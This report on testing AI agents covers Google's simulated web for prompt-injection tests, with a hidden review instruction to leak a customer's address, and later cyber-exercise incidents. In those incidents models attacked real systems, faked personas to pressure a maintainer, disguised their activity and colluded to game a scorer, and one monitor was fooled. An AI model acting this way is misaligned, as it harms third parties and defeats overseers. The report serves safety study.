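The engineers can only remove clues they know about, and they probably learn of many from what the model writes. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did more often than its predecessor. If the agents stopped remarking on odd addresses, this would show that the addresses no longer looked odd to them, but they might still suspect a test for other reasons. For example, language models are trained on a lot of text about YouTube and may notice that a famous channel is missing. An agent that follows a link to a site nobody has built presumably gets an error, and several errors in a row would also be suspicious.

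Disguising the network from a coding agent would be harder still, though Mediasat reports that Google's engineers think the same design could work for such agents. A browsing agent mostly sees pages, but a coding agent with a command line could look up who issued YouTube's certificate and find an authority that doesn't exist outside the simulation. The engineers would have to hide that too, or accept that some agents will discover the imitation.

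### Instructions hidden in web pages

Google uses Mirror Dimension mainly to test the agent's defences against indirect prompt injection, the hidden-instruction trick that some sellers used in Magentic Marketplace. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls this the primary new threat to all browsers with agents. An attacker can put the instructions in a customer review or an advertisement without owning the site.

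Suppose a review of a lamp includes an instruction for AI agents to send the customer's address to a "warranty service". A person would ignore it, but an agent receives the review and the customer's request as parts of one input, and has to work out that it should obey only the request. If it fails, it may send the address without the customer seeing the instruction.

The engineers can plant instructions in the visible text, in images, in the labels that screen readers use, or in tools that a site offers to agents. They can do this at any point in a task, such as on the payment page, after the agent has taken many steps without meeting an attack. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala says they can also change the content while the agent is moving between pages. Infobae reports that the team wants agents to learn which information they need and when to ask the user before acting.

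An engineer working by hand can write and try a few dozen attacks a day. Mediasat reports that the automated system produces more than 1,000 variants a day per engineer, over 30 times as many. These figures don't measure how many of the attacks succeeded or how many weaknesses the engineers found and repaired.

It also matters how different the variants are. If an agent resisted 1,000 unrelated attacks, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate for attacks of that kind would be about 0.3%. Suppose instead that the variants are 20 ideas in 50 wordings each, and that the wording makes no difference. The engineers have then really run 20 tests, and the limit is

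1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

or 14%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because wording does matter to language models. Neither limit covers an idea that the system never generates, and real attackers will look for exactly those.

### How close is it to the live web?

The published results cover output and the clues that engineers found and removed. They don't establish that an agent that resists an attack in Mirror Dimension would also resist it on a real site. Mediasat's detailed summary includes no comparison between the two.

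Google is in a good position to compare its imitation with the real web, because it owns some of the sites it imitates. Engineers could open test accounts on the real YouTube, put a harmless hidden instruction under one of their own videos, and give the same agent the same task there and in the imitation. If, for example, the agent followed the instruction in 2% of runs in the imitation and 6% on the real site, the imitation would understate the risk. Ordinary tasks would be easier to compare, since looking up a recipe on a live site harms nobody.

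Some indirect evidence supports Google's effort to add detail. Microsoft's agent did much better on the real Hugging Face site after practising in a detailed imitation than in a simple one. But that experiment was about training, so it doesn't show that test results in a detailed imitation are accurate.

WebArena, which Shuyan Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released in 2023, instead achieves realism by running most of its sites on existing open-source software, filled with data from real sites. It has only a handful of sites, mainly a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service, with a map and an encyclopaedia for reference. The code-hosting service is a working copy of GitLab, which many companies use, so an agent sees the same menus and error messages it would see at work. A site that an agent wrote from a specification is unlikely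 to be as detailed.

Mirror Dimension has far more variety than WebArena, and an agent can choose where to go by typing a familiar address, so it is better for finding attacks that work only on certain kinds of site. WebArena is more useful for comparing agents, because anyone can install it and run the same 812 tasks. In its developers' tests, people completed 78% of a sample of the tasks, compared with 14% for the best GPT-4 agent at the time, so broken sites weren't the main reason for low scores. Mirror Dimension is an internal Google system, though Infobae reports that the company wants its other research teams to be able to use it.

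Academic researchers have since built environments that share some of Mirror Dimension's aims. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* presents a simulated web for security tests, with tasks that span several connected applications. The connections matter because an agent may read a hidden instruction on a shopping site and act on it in the user's email. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* rebuilds real sites with working databases, but these sites, like the generated office applications, are for training agents.

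### Could it teach models to doubt the real web?

Better imitations may have a drawback, because a model that has spent much of its training on fake sites at familiar addresses might come to doubt real ones. Testing alone can't cause this, because it doesn't change the model, but Google discusses the need for such an environment in both training and evaluation. Future models may also learn from published descriptions of Mirror Dimension.

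A perfect imitation would do little harm of this kind through practice alone, because it would contain no sign that the site was fake. Nearly perfect imitations are riskier. If a model scores better when it spots the fakes, it will learn to look for small signs, many of which also appear on real sites. Real web addresses often contain odd parameters, and real pages are often half-broken, so a model that treats these as evidence of a test will often be wrong on the live web.

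Bharadwaj and Kirk found that longer reinforcement learning made an Olmo model more aware of being tested. This fits the worry, but they varied the amount of training, not how well the environments were disguised. A researcher could test the worry directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one on sites openly labelled as practice and the other on disguised ones. The researcher could then send both copies to real sites and compare how often each mistook them for fakes.

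Attackers can already exploit this kind of doubt. According to Mediasat, a hacking group called Aur0ra repeatedly told the coding agent Cursor that the malicious operations were only a simulation in a test environment. A model that has often been in convincing simulations has more reason to believe such a claim. In some cyber exercises, models concluded that real systems were simulated without an attacker persuading them.

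## Cyber exercises in which models took real systems for simulated ones

The attackers who deceived Cursor told it that their targets were simulated, though they knew the targets were real. Anthropic accidentally gave its own models much the same false assurance.

Anthropic uses an exercise called capture the flag to test how well its models can break into computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine. In exercises built by an outside company, Irregular, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines did have internet access. The prompt also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

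In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own test agents had entered the systems of the AI site Hugging Face, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), groups these runs into three incidents. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done the same in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

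Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how likely a model is to attack a real system when it can. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a working connection. A model also has no reason to look further if it finds the flag where it should be, and in two of the three incidents the model had trouble reaching its intended target.

### What the three models decided

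Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company it had found was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Its mistake was therefore about whether it had permission to attack the company. When Anthropic later replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

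Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install software. It wrote that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it again concluded that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' certificates and because the computers showed the year as 2026. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise and then entered a real security company's database.

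The third was an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was in a sealed replica, and mistook other companies' computers for the targets of rival contestants. After breaking into some of these computers, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

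In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that only the newest of the three models had stopped, but warned that the comparison was not controlled. The models had seen different evidence, since Opus 4.7 had found a company with the right name, while the internal model had found one unrelated to its task.

### Replaying the decision to stop

Anthropic later reran the internal model from a point shortly before it had stopped, with another Claude model simulating the computers' replies. The table shows how often the internal model backed off within ten actions.

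| Change to the run | Backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Details changed to look fake, such as an invented company name | 0% |
| Inserted thought that the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Inserted neutral thought | 14% |
| Inserted thought that the environment is real | 100% |

The model did care whether the company was real, but it rarely reached that conclusion on its own. The original decision to stop was therefore partly luck. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, the chance that it would stop within the next 120 would be

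1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49

or about one in two. But its decisions may not be independent. If the same argument persuades it to continue each time, it could go on indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which description is closer to the truth.

### Were the certificates and the date good evidence?

Mythos 5's suspicion of the certificates had some basis, since sealed test webs such as Google's Mirror Dimension do use unusual ones. But an unfamiliar certificate is weak evidence of a test, because some real networks also use their own certificates to inspect traffic. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility when Anthropic questioned it in a replay. The date was no evidence of a test, because people always use a model after its training data ends, so it will see unexpectedly late dates in real work too.

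The model had a better reason in Anthropic's assurance that everything was simulated. Suppose that this justified odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation. The model then makes five independent observations, each three times as likely on the real internet. The odds of real to simulated become

3⁵ : 99 = 243 : 99

which is a 71% chance that the internet is real. A model that explains away each observation separately, and returns to 99 to 1 every time, will never get there.

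Mythos 5 seems to have reasoned in this way. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each reply it had received from the computers, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79% of them to be from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 clearly treated a reply as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias because the copies hadn't received the false assurance, and because Anthropic asked them directly but could only count what the model volunteered during the run. The same comparison for the internal model, limited to the period when it was debating the question, gave 66% and 31%.

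Replays in which Anthropic changed the clues provide better evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the harmful package, it said the target might be real in about 11% of replays, rising to 88% when the signs of the real internet were clearer. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays regardless of those signs. It gave up that route only when a line in the computer's output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

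Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found hints of doubts that the model hadn't written down. Anthropic considers these hints inconclusive, partly because the tool that translates activations into words can produce false descriptions.

### Operational failure or recklessness?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models had arguably been reasonable to believe what Anthropic told them. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly attributed the incidents to this false information rather than to a model deciding to break out.

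Proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents, but the failure to provide it explains only how the models could reach real systems. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, so a false belief about the environment can't excuse its actions. Such a belief is also a poor excuse for Mythos 5, whose actions barely changed when it acknowledged that the target might be real.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that its earlier view relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. But the models kept to their assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

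There is also a simple argument that a model should hold back when it is unsure. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Suppose that harming a real company is 1,000 times as bad as failing to capture a flag. Going ahead is then worthwhile only if the chance of a real target is below

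1 / 1,000 = 0.1%

Even an estimate of 1% is ten times too high.

A model that applied this rule everywhere would refuse any realistic exercise, and testers would never learn what it can do. A model that is unsure can instead stop and report the problem, if the testers give it a way to do so. In another set of replays, Anthropic offered the internal model a command that ended a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. Each replay started at the point where the model found that its target was down, and in every one it used the command within four turns.

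It is hard to tell whether newer models would do better. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. As with the blackmail rates, this is little evidence of what they do when they don't suspect a test.

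METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents. Anthropic says METR will have wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerned the company's use of AI in its own research and was separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

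### What flawed training may have contributed

Anthropic suspects that its models learned some of this recklessness in training environments that rewarded cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments, some of which had allowed reward hacking in real training runs. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several released models did.

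This agrees with the earlier experiments on reward hacking, but it doesn't explain what happened with Mythos 5. Anthropic looked for the origin of that model's biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on.

### The UK institute's runs with internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access to measure what they could do with the resources of a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI ran seven models on its exercises, 122 times in total. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions, all on the live internet, in 10 of those runs.

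Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed harmful code to a public software project, then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

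Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The runs weren't independent, so this difference is less reliable than it looks. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The invented people don't show that the agents knew, since an agent that thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise would still have needed the maintainer's approval. The exercise was partly to blame for the rule-breaking, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Other agents broke the rules even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

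Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, but five of the seven models took no such action under it. Those five had only 44 runs between them. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls the attacks "genie behavior", an apt name for fulfilling a request in a way nobody wanted.

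### The message board and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, without mistaking it for a simulation. In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on security exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

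Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to the program that scored the exercises. The exercise designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be solved in the intended way. Agents given these targets still tried to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face's systems to find out how the scorer worked.

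The agents also believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they put great effort into making their work look legitimate. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that checked transcripts this way.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out hundreds of assignments, which others divided up and passed on. Some gave up the chance to finish their own tasks so they could gather information for the rest, sometimes after another agent pressed them to. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the shared project and were inclined to help their peers.

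On Moltbook, by contrast, agents rarely replied to one another. They had no common problem to solve, whereas an agent on OpenAI's board could get something useful by asking. The models and their training also differed. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, so those agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

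The 90% figure applies only to agents that had found the board and were active on it. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, although it was one of the two models involved. They couldn't question the other, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

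### What testers changed

Anthropic paused cyber tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, then resumed them under new rules. Testers should run these exercises without internet access by default and check the isolation before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a solution elsewhere. If an exercise needs the internet, Anthropic and the testers will first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted area.

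The prompt has to state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the isolation fails. If the prompt says "You do not have internet access" and someone misconfigures a machine, the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to think a real website is fake.

Even a clear instruction may become less effective during a long run. Anthropic replayed runs in which Mythos 5 had already begun to misbehave, and inserted a reminder of the permitted scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when there were three further steps in between. An instruction given at the start might work better than these late reminders, but it would have to keep working for the whole run, and the runs in the incidents lasted from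 10 to 34 hours.

Testers should therefore also monitor each run live. Under Anthropic's rules, a monitor tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the permitted scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person. AISI is also introducing live monitoring, along with tighter limits on internet access. In July, its general security system detected the agents only after they had acted.

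A monitor can make the same mistake as the model it watches. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on transcripts of the incidents, those designed to block actions as they happen reliably caught the misconduct. Another kind, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. A record of which computers the agent contacted would have shown that it was real.
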